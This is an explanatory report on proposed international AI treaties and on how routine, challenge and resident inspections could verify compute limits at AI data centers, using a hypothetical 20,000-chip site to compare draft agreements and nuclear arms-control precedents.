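# Routine Inspections and Resident Inspectors in Proposed AI Agreements

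## What inspectors would check at an AI data center

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties and technical plans that would let outside inspectors into the data centers where companies and governments train and run AI. The inspectors would check that a state is keeping to the limits it has accepted, such as a cap on the size of AI models developed on its territory. The closest existing equivalent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities to confirm that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. The drafters broadly agree that on-site inspections are necessary, but they differ on how often inspectors should visit, how much warning they should give, and whether some should be stationed at the site permanently.

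No AI agreement with inspections is in force. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, but the standards are voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The one-page text has six corporate signatories and sets no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). A nine-government accord in November aims to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). That same month, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states could constrain frontier AI in ways that can be verified and audited.

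### Chips, servers and buildings

An AI data center is an industrial building, or a group of them, full of computers. The AI chip matters most to an inspector. It is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, divides a data center into nested layers. GPUs sit inside servers, along with ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Switches connect the servers to one another. The lighting, cooling and power supply form the outermost layer. The servers stand in standard racks, which SpaceDaily likens to metal closets lined up in rows.

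The largest AI data centers cover millions of square feet and need hundreds of megawatts of power, sometimes a gigawatt, and their racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs (Fortune, 2026). The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The reporter who toured server halls for Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) found them remarkably uneventful and concluded that companies could show the public how they work without giving away secrets. This is reassuring for owners but a problem for inspectors, because a rack looks much the same whatever it is computing.

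Lindmoor is a hypothetical data center, owned by a private company, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each server holds eight chips and each rack holds four servers, so the site has 2,500 servers in 625 racks. They fill two halls behind a single fence, with one loading dock. Lindmoor is a declared data center because the state where it stands has reported its location and chips under an agreement. Chips differ in computing power, so drafters often measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one H100 chip, which gives Lindmoor a capacity of 20,000 H100-equivalents.

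### Training, inference and FLOP

Lindmoor's chips can do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, many chips work together to produce a model by processing a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of chips running for weeks or months to make thousands or millions of these adjustments. Inference means using a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

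The usual measure of both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Shavit gives an H100's speed as about 10^15 operations per second, so Lindmoor would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day at full speed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly 10^25 FLOP as the amount needed to train the most powerful models of 2024. Lindmoor could do that much in six days at full speed, or in about two weeks at 40 percent of full speed. A site with 200 chips would need more than a year and a half at full speed. A limit set in FLOP can therefore restrict the largest developers without affecting small users.

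An agreement can cap the number of operations used in one training run or a site's capacity in operations per second (FLOP/s). Wasil and colleagues accordingly aim to detect both unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers.

Inspectors would count computation because it is easier to verify than the qualities that make a model dangerous. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, starts from the premise that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Frontier AI requires computing power, which can be counted and is detectable in large concentrations. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that a government can withhold, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

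Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the size of a training run as a proxy for danger but expect it to become less reliable. Better algorithms will let developers reach a given capability with less computation, and more of the risk will come from inference and from further training of existing models. Any fixed FLOP limit would need revision, and so would the list of sites worth inspecting.

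### Checking the chips and checking their use

An inspector at Lindmoor may have to establish that the 20,000 declared chips are present and unaltered, and may also have to establish that nobody has used them for anything the agreement forbids. These are separate tasks, and one is much harder than the other.

Inspectors would check hardware mostly by comparing chips with records. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the state reports its sites and chips to a registry, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is there. They think this is possible with today's technology, provided states grant the access. To check a single chip, Shavit proposes that the inspector compare its serial number with the one requested, which shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip or substituted another. The inspector then reads any log the chip has kept and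 looks for signs that someone has tampered with the logging. Since the chips sit in removable servers, the owner could also send the selected chips to a neutral site so that no foreigners enter the building.

Chip-use verification, the check on what the chips are computing, is harder because the forbidden activity needs no special equipment. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart study points out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.) According to Shavit, training a beneficial model and training a criminal one may differ only in code and data. An operator could hand over records of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them on machines that both sides trust. But this could expose code and weights, which are among the most valuable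 secrets a company or government has. Sensors that measure only power draw or network traffic reveal less, and a state willing to train a little more slowly might disguise its training as inference.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a measure that would let inspectors address part of this problem by checking hardware. Operators would divide their chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. This would make training across many groups impractical while still allowing text-based inference, and inspectors could examine the network equipment without seeing any code. The slow connections might also hinder some legitimate work, such as inference on video.

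Experts disagree about how soon inspectors could reliably verify what a data center's chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "large leap" from locating a data center to determining its use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on data center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Experts cited in the UN brief differed even more widely on building the checks into hardware. Some expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

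The two jobs also differ in how quickly an operator could change what inspectors are checking. Moving chips is physical labor. When Elon Musk wanted Twitter's servers out of a Sacramento facility in a hurry, his team and a hired moving company took three days to move about 700 racks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*, and the servers were unstable for two months afterwards. Emptying Lindmoor would be a job of similar size, though a few servers could leave in an hour or two. But an operator can stop a training run with a command and have the same chips serving customers minutes later.

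An inspector who announces a visit a day ahead will probably find most of the chips but may find no trace of what they were used for. Checking what runs on the day of the visit proves very little, so the evidence of use has to exist before anyone arrives, in logs or meter readings that the operator cannot rewrite. Shavit proposes that chips save their records at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent data just beforehand. Although hardware is slow to move, Scher and Thiergart worry that visits might be too rare to catch operators who move chips out, use them for forbidden work elsewhere and bring them back. In that case, they propose cameras and perimeter controls.

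### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under standing rules. Inspectors would visit Lindmoor when its turn came, without suspecting a violation. A challenge inspection is a response to a suspicion. Another state might ask for an immediate visit because it has satellite pictures of trucks at Lindmoor's loading dock at night, or because it suspects an undeclared warehouse. Wasil and colleagues base their model on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose member states can request a challenge inspection at short notice.

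Routine visits cannot replace challenge inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The stronger system that followed, which gave inspectors wider rights to visit other sites, has no known major failure.

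Most of the methods in the AI proposals come from this nuclear experience. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Under earlier treaties, the two sides used portal monitoring, in which about 30 foreign monitors lived beside a missile factory, watched its fence and examined large loads leaving through designated gates, without entering the plant. The IAEA stores nuclear material in containers with tamper-evident seals and films it. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nothing suspicious, inspectors don't need to repeat last year's count. These methods track objects, so they would work well for Lindmoor's chips, but an intact seal on a server doesn't show which programs ran on it.

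### The choices in an inspection regime

Whoever writes the rules for Lindmoor has to settle at least six things.

- Frequency: Inspectors could come once a year or once a month. A two-week training run fits between monthly visits, so even a busy schedule depends on the records kept in between. The number can also become a political prize. In early 1963 a single figure marked the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete nuclear test ban, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026); it was the yearly quota of on-site inspections.

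- Notice: This is the time between telling the host that inspectors are coming and their entry. With three days' notice, Lindmoor's operator could bring back racks it had lent to a secret project. With one hour it could still stop a program, but it could not refill a hall.

- Selection: Inspectors may visit every declared site in turn or draw sites by lot. Suppose Lindmoor is one of ten in its country and inspectors draw two each quarter. Its managers then never know whether they are next. The same choice comes up inside the building, where a team might open 50 of the 2,500 servers. Baker's point about random sampling is that it saves effort without telling the host which items are safe to misuse.

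- Access: Inspectors might read serial numbers in both halls but stay out of the control room, or they might put questions to the logs through software that returns only a yes or a no. Rules of this sort, which let the host hide unrelated secrets, go by the name of managed access. Wasil and colleagues would give inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run and too little to learn exactly what tasks the chips perform.

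- Length of stay: A team could check its sample at Lindmoor and fly home the next day. Alternatively, resident inspectors could take an office by the loading dock and stay for years. Continuous monitoring may also mean instruments that never switch off, with or without people beside them. The most demanding drafts, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), require continuous verification on site.

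- Inspectors: The people at Lindmoor's gate could be officials of a rival state, as under the American and Russian treaties, or staff of an international agency like the IAEA. They could also be the host country's own regulators, whose reports other states would then have to believe. Lindmoor's owner would probably fear the rival's engineers most, and the rival might trust nobody else. For the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the difficulty of finding an auditor whom all sides trust is one of the attractions of building the checks into the hardware.

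## Draft treaties that grant inspection rights and leave the schedule open

The earliest drafts settle few of these six choices. They deal mostly with the computing limit and leave much of how to verify compliance to later negotiation.

### Treaties built around a computing limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a full treaty text with two limits. Above 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, developers would have to follow national safety rules. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, states would ban all civilian and military development.

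Article V, on monitoring, would require each state to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of AI chips. The reporting procedure would have to allow "comprehensive verification of advanced hardware in declared facilities" and the detection of secret ones. But the article grants no right of entry. States recognize the need for "a protocol allowing for investigation by independent evaluators within their borders" and promise to negotiate one in good faith. In Article VI, they similarly promise to negotiate an international agency to verify compliance. If the treaty came into force, Lindmoor's government would have to declare the site's 20,000 chips, but foreign inspectors would not yet have the right to enter and count them.

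The draft does not set a number of visits or a notice period, and it does not provide for random selection or resident inspectors. But diplomats would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty and the Moratorium Threshold. In a forum post of the same title, one of the drafters asked for follow-up work to strengthen the treaty and describe its computing limits in more detail.

Miotti drew partly on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge drafted in 2023. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), Bilge's treaty would create an international commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

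Limits this low make visits hard to time. At full speed, Lindmoor would pass 10^23 FLOP in under an hour and a half and 10^24 in about 14 hours. Inspectors would be very unlikely to witness such a run unless they were already in the building.

Miotti and Bilge later worked with Dave Kasten and James Newport on *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. It first calls on countries to set up laws and institutions immediately to prevent superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything) for 20 years. It then calls for an international oversight system that can survive rivalry between governments. National regulators would therefore monitor a site like Lindmoor before any international body did.

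The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024, according to its post *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten set out the provisions the following year. Developers would need approval to exceed a computing threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model during development. States would have to pause any model the institutes judged too dangerous.

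Scholefield and colleagues list customs and financial data, remote monitoring, tracking hardware in the chips, and "on-site routine inspections or challenge inspections" as ways to check compliance. The "or" leaves open whether there would be any routine inspections. They suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, because this could reduce suspicion between states. They give no frequency or notice period and don't mention random selection or a permanent presence. The only intervals in the proposal are those between tests of a model, and the safety institutes would approve those intervals.

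### Inspections as the last phase

For Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, inspections are a long-term goal. He explores four institutions for governing advanced AI. One is an International AI Agency, which would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. He sketches five phases:

1. National safety institutes test the newest models.
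2. The institutes start sharing data and methods.
3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then with trials of cryptographic checks from a distance.
5. Inspectors enter data centers, on a trial basis.

Even in the fifth phase, Belfield would send inspectors only to the largest clusters, where they might open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. They would not need to examine the code or data behind a training run. They might never visit Lindmoor, because it has 20,000 H100-equivalents and Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions if trends continue.

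Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which inspectors would audit a register of advanced chips. They would visit suppliers at random, from chip factories to data centers. A large training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably be enough to reveal a diversion. Belfield does not specify how many visits inspectors would make or how much notice they would give, and he does not propose permanent posts for them.

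Belfield's caution comes from the history of arms control. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up agreements during the Cold War. The agreements the two sides reached in the early 1970s relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites and other intelligence. The IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding. Belfield thinks AI institutions could also take years or decades to build.

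Another design would reduce the need for international inspectors. Belfield compares his agency with the International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield's agency would monitor individual firms and facilities and might send its own inspectors. If the certifiers only had to judge whether Lindmoor's government regulated AI properly, that government would decide when visits to Lindmoor took place.

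The 2026 proposals give routine visits more prominence. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, outlines a new body modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It would visit the top tier of facilities routinely and send further inspections when something looked wrong. In the model that Martin and Kelly published in *Just Security* that November, verification, reporting and independent audits apply to the deployment of frontier AI as well as its development. Auditors therefore can't simply time visits around training runs, because a deployed model may be in use every day for years after training ends. The drafts from MIRI do contain numbers.

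### The case for settling the details later

Drafters have good reasons to keep such numbers out of a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is fairly specific, but its drafters describe their numbers as guesses. They leave most details to annexes and think the final treaty might plausibly omit them. Their precedent is the NPT, whose parties settled the details of nuclear safeguards in separate agreements.

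The IAEA's history gives this argument some support. Belfield points out that the agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The rules became much more intrusive later, and 178 of the 193 UN member states now belong to the agency. If the founders had insisted on today's inspections in 1957, some of those states might never have joined.

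AI also changes faster than nuclear technology did. Miotti's draft provides for a yearly review of the computing limit, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who would revise such limits as often as every couple of months. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five earlier security agreements for lessons, including how to keep up with technical change.

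The right number of visits depends partly on the available instruments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits it discusses, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

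Suppose a treaty gave Lindmoor twelve visits a year because inspectors had no better method. Two years later, engineers might find a way for chips to keep records that the owner could not alter. Four visits might then be enough, but any state that preferred twelve could block an amendment to lower the number.

Open terms can also make a treaty easier to sign. Under a framework convention, states first accept broad duties and then specify them in protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes such a convention and leaves the monitoring agency to a later protocol. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* similarly proposes safety requirements broad enough for working groups to adapt the technical standards over time.

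An early dispute over the number of inspections may even prevent an agreement. After disagreeing over the inspection quota in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, so more technical work would not necessarily have settled the dispute.

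### How delay could empty the right to inspect

But underground tests were also the tests that most needed inspectors. If governments sign an AI treaty now and negotiate inspections later, they could similarly end up with rules for what satellites can see and no agreed way to check what happens inside buildings.

A treaty that grants a right of entry but sets no deadline for admitting inspectors can let the host government delay them. Suppose an agency asks to visit Lindmoor on Monday. The government agrees in principle but says the site is replacing its cooling equipment and suggests a date three weeks away. A visa problem then delays the visit further. The government has not refused the inspection, but Lindmoor needs only 14 hours to pass Miotti's Moratorium Threshold.

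A deadline for access would make delay itself a violation. If the host had to admit inspectors within 24 hours and took 25, other states could respond without having to prove what the chips had been doing. Similarly, an agency with a right to four visits a year could report that it had received only two, whereas without a set number it could only complain that the host was being slow.

Article III of the NPT omits the inspection schedule but requires states to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days and to bring them into force within 18 months of starting. North Korea joined in 1985 but had no agreement in force until 1992. An agreement can therefore be years late even when the treaty sets a deadline, and Miotti's draft sets no date for either the protocol or the agency.

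Later bargaining may also produce nothing. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system. When governments tried to add a verification protocol in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because it feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield recounts. States never adopted the protocol. AI companies also have trade secrets, and would have just as much reason to lobby after the main treaty was signed.

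Belfield's chip agreement could keep pressure on countries after they sign, because they would receive advanced chips only if they complied with the agency's standards. Chips become outdated within a few years, so buyers would have to keep returning for new ones, and the agency could ask for better access each time. This could work well against importers, but it would do much less to open American data centers to inspectors, since the United States and its allies control the supply. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably begin without China. The method would therefore have the least influence over the United States and China, the two countries whose participation Scholefield and colleagues consider essential.

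Without a routine schedule, an agreement would have to rely more on challenge inspections. AMC Insights observes that states often don't use their right to request them. A request amounts to a public accusation, which a government may avoid making for diplomatic reasons. If the parties agree on how often routine visits occur, inspectors can visit Lindmoor without anyone accusing its government of cheating.

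Agreeing on a number of inspections doesn't guarantee entry, however. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, but Russia suspended its participation on February 21, 2023. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defense think tank, Russia continued to observe the warhead limits, but inspections and notifications effectively ended. The treaty expired three years later with no inspections restored. Because the treaty set a quota, though, other governments could see exactly what Russia was withholding.

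### Treaty text or annex

Numbers in the main text of a treaty are hard to change. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that New START allows fewer inspections a year than its predecessor, START I. That change came with a new treaty. Negotiating a new treaty for each change would be far too slow for AI if the computing limits themselves needed revision every few months.

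The Chemical Weapons Convention is more flexible. Its detailed inspection rules are in a Verification Annex that binds states just as the main text does, but states can change most of the annex's technical provisions by a simpler procedure than a full amendment. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections from this procedure, presumably because they were the most sensitive. An AI treaty could do the same, making the number of routine visits to sites like Lindmoor easy to revise and the notice period for challenge inspections hard to change.

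Some supporters of framework conventions would include verification from the start. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, as summarized by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend specifying the verification mechanisms and creating an institution to run them. They would also list the future protocols in advance, with a timeline for negotiating each one.

The annex could also contain a provisional schedule, such as four visits a year at 48 hours' notice, that applies from the first day until the parties agree on something else. The figures could be guesses, as they are in the annotated draft, and still be useful. If later talks stalled, inspectors would keep coming four times a year, and a government that wanted fewer visits would have to negotiate a change.

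## The case for periodic visits

Four visits a year would leave Lindmoor without an inspector for about three months at a time. Supporters of periodic visits think seals and cameras could cover these gaps, as they do at nuclear sites. They also think states could start the visits soon, because counting chips doesn't require new technology.

As Baker notes, the IAEA uses seals and cameras partly to save money on inspections, and it checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Inspections may not be the only reason. Iraq planned a diversion but gave it up after wartime bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Yugoslavia also planned one but canceled its weapons program before reaching that stage. Syria, North Korea and Iran built undeclared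 facilities, perhaps because they expected inspectors to detect diversion at declared ones.

### A visit to Lindmoor

Wasil and colleagues list what inspectors should examine at a data center, and Scher and Thiergart assess the available methods. Baker adapts nuclear inspections to AI chips in the most detail, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. A visit to Lindmoor that combined their ideas might go as follows.

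Before a visit, inspectors would need a list of the chips that should be at the site. Scher and Thiergart would have owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry after every sale. The first version of the register would be the hardest to compile, because millions of AI chips already exist and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. New chips would be easier to track, since they come from fewer than 20 factories. Registration has to start at the factory because a state could otherwise hide chips that inspectors had never counted. Power use probably wouldn't reveal a secret site with 5,000 H100s, since it would use only about as much as 5,500 American homes.

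The state would also report Lindmoor's floor plan, as states do for nuclear facilities. A dishonest state could falsify both the floor plan and the register, but Baker points out that detailed lies are easier to disprove. If the register lists every rack, a single rack that doesn't match it is evidence of a false declaration.

On arrival, some inspectors would stand at the exits so that staff couldn't move chips out of a room before the team reached it. The others would compare the 625 racks and 2,500 servers with the register, looking for extra chips as well as missing ones, because an operator could use undeclared chips for forbidden work. Baker suggests three places to look: among the declared servers, in rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and in rooms left off the floor plan.

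The electricity supply offers another check. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so Lindmoor should need about 26 megawatts. A much higher reading could indicate undeclared chips. The comparison would be harder at a site that mixed old and new chips or did a lot of other computing.

**Serial numbers.** The team would then pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If a tenth of Lindmoor's chips were missing, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. The operator might claim that the missing chips had just left for another site, so Baker would require data centers to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them out. Inspectors would also check some chips from the racks against the register, which could expose undeclared ones.

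But a state could forge ordinary serial numbers, so Scher and Thiergart would prefer an identity based on a secret key inside the chip or on a physical feature that nobody can copy. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it's unclear whether it would withstand an attack by a determined government.

**Tampering.** Inspectors could examine the same sample for signs that someone had altered the chips. This check matters only if the agreement relies on a mechanism in the chips, such as one that records their activity or reports their location. It would be easy if the chips came in tamper-evident packaging, but much harder if inspectors had to look for subtle changes to an ordinary chip.

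Next, the team would compare each seal's identifier with the record from the previous visit and check the seal for damage. It would also check its own equipment. IAEA inspectors put tamper-evident devices on their cameras, authenticate the data and test the instruments, because a host could otherwise feed them false footage.

Scher and Thiergart would point the cameras at the chips to detect anyone removing, adding or modifying them. Three months of footage from two halls would take a long time to review, and they suggest that AI models trusted by both sides could search it for violations.

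Seals would probably work less well at Lindmoor than at a nuclear store. Nuclear material can stay in a closed container for years, but technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, so seals would often be broken for legitimate reasons. Inspectors would have to match every broken seal with a repair record and the footage from that day, and an operator who wanted to tamper with a server could schedule a repair as a pretext.

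If the chips kept activity logs, inspectors could check the logs to see whether the operator had stayed within the agreed limits and run only licensed code. Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors examine the records of large training runs. They warn that an operator could falsify the logs, just as it could hide unauthorized hardware.

**Discrepancies.** Suppose the operator can't produce three of the 50 chips and says they are away for repair. The team would ask for the shipping papers and compare them with the camera footage. Such requests can be useful even when a government lies. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a mineral called barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

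If the operator could not account for the missing chips, the team would report them to its agency. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement to other work. So do Wasil and colleagues, although they would respond less severely to small-scale chip smuggling than to an illegal training run. An agreement would therefore have to settle how many missing chips count as a violation and how long the operator has to explain them.

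### Interval, surprise and random selection

Wasil and colleagues call for periodic inspections but don't say how often they should happen. They cite the 18 inspections a year under New START as a precedent for a limited number of structured visits to count hardware. But that quota covered all of a country's long-range nuclear forces, so it doesn't show how often to visit each data center. They mention short notice only for challenge inspections and don't propose choosing data centers at random.

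Scher and Thiergart give no interval or notice period for routine visits either. They would check a random sample of chips, and they recommend "regular random physical inspections" in their discussion of network equipment.

Baker says inspections should often come at short notice and at random times, and inspectors should rely heavily on random samples once inside. Under the IAEA's older agreements, inspectors had to give 24 hours' notice. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules from the 1990s, admit inspectors to declared sites with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

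Baker doesn't recommend an interval, but the IAEA's figures give a rough idea of what states have accepted. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and had some 700 facilities under safeguards, or about four inspections per facility each year. The rate varies considerably between facilities. Once the agency has concluded that a state with an Additional Protocol has no secret nuclear facilities, it inspects the declared ones less often and analyzes fewer samples. An AI agency could similarly begin with frequent visits and reduce them as it became more confident.

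A cost estimate in the same study suggests a much slower schedule. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Even with 2.5 billion suitable chips in the world, inspectors could have a 90 percent chance of catching it by examining 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

This makes the workload look manageable, but it depends on the assumption. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 300 times the Moratorium Threshold in Miotti's treaty. Annual checks might be enough to enforce a limit as high as 3 × 10^26 FLOP. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which Lindmoor could pass in 14 hours, inspectors would need either far more frequent visits or reliable records of what happened between visits.

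### What could begin now

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each measure and estimate how long it would take to design and put in place. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
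| Inspectors count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Perimeter and portal monitoring | High | Under 2 years |
| Chip identities that are hard to forge | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper evidence for chips, including video surveillance and seals | High | 1–5 years |
| Inspectors review code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Inspectors rerun a sample of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |

Data centers already have cameras as standard, so the main change would be to give inspectors access to the footage or, more likely, let them install their own cameras. Existing fences and cameras would probably also be good enough for perimeter and portal monitoring if both sides could monitor them jointly. The range for tamper evidence is wide because inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, while others would require new chips.

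These estimates depend on strong political support. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments would respond to AI as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic. They made the ratings quickly and have low confidence in most of them. "Under 1 year" therefore estimates how fast governments could act once they had decided to, and is weak evidence of when inspections are likely to begin.

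Political support matters so much because Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to make up for missing technology. For example, servers around the world could in principle verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals, and no foreigner would have to enter the building. But Scher and Thiergart think a secure version of this is at least two years away. Until then, an inspector can go to the rack and read the chip's serial number.

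The same exchange is possible for software. Engineers may eventually build hardware that can confirm what a program does without revealing its code, but an inspector could read the code today if the host allowed it. In both cases the host saves years of engineering by letting inspectors see more, and if it refuses, the inspectors have no other way to check. Scher and Thiergart accept that this makes the low-tech approach politically difficult.

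Governments could make access easier to grant by planning for it. Scher and Thiergart advise them to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites and separate from other computing. They also suggest gathering AI chips into fewer buildings, though the chips' owners and users can stay the same. These decisions are much easier to make before construction than after an agreement, when a state might have to choose between moving a data center and admitting foreigners to a military base.

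### What ran last week

Even if the team finds all 20,000 chips at Lindmoor and accounts for every seal, the operator could have trained a forbidden model the week before. This is the main weakness of periodic visits, and better counting would not fix it.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge in a note to one of their diagrams that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training. Many advanced chips already in use lack logging mechanisms, so states might have to retrofit them or phase them out.

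Scher and Thiergart reply that the operator could account for the chips' time by keeping a detailed registry of their work. Inspectors would verify enough of the entries to show that too little time remained for a violation. They could combine the methods already described: rerunning a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust, reading the code, and limiting the connections between groups of chips.

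At Lindmoor, the operator would have to account for about 92 percent of each week's chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP. The site has 3.36 million chip-hours available per week, and such a run would need about 280,000 of them at full speed. Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across visits, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later. If 8 percent went unexplained every week, Lindmoor could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks.

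Even honest records may be too imprecise to rule out hidden work. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could use that gap to hide other work.

The methods would also become available at different times. Operators could start keeping detailed registries within a year, but Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted data center could take one to six years. Until then, inspectors might have a full set of records but no way to test them without reading the code.

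The first visits need not wait for that. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore favors starting with an incomplete system that gives inspectors enough authority to close the gaps quickly if governments later want to. At Lindmoor, inspectors might only count chips in the first year, but the agreement would already give them the right to read the chips' logs once the chips could record them reliably.

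## The case for continuous verification on site

MIRI's draft would instead give inspectors ongoing access to Lindmoor's chips from the beginning and make inspections rarer as the instruments improved.

MIRI's plan has two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a treaty for all states, available on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, begins as a deal between the United States and China. One of the four, Aaron Scher, wrote the earlier study with Thiergart.

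### Who would run the inspections

The inspection articles in the two versions are nearly identical, but different bodies would apply them. The website draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which would be modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and have its own inspectors. In the November agreement, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate inspections that the member states carried out themselves.

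| | Website draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Who monitors declared sites | ISIA | The parties, coordinated by the CTB |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and ISIA may watch | 14 days' notice, and the CTB must approve |
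| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

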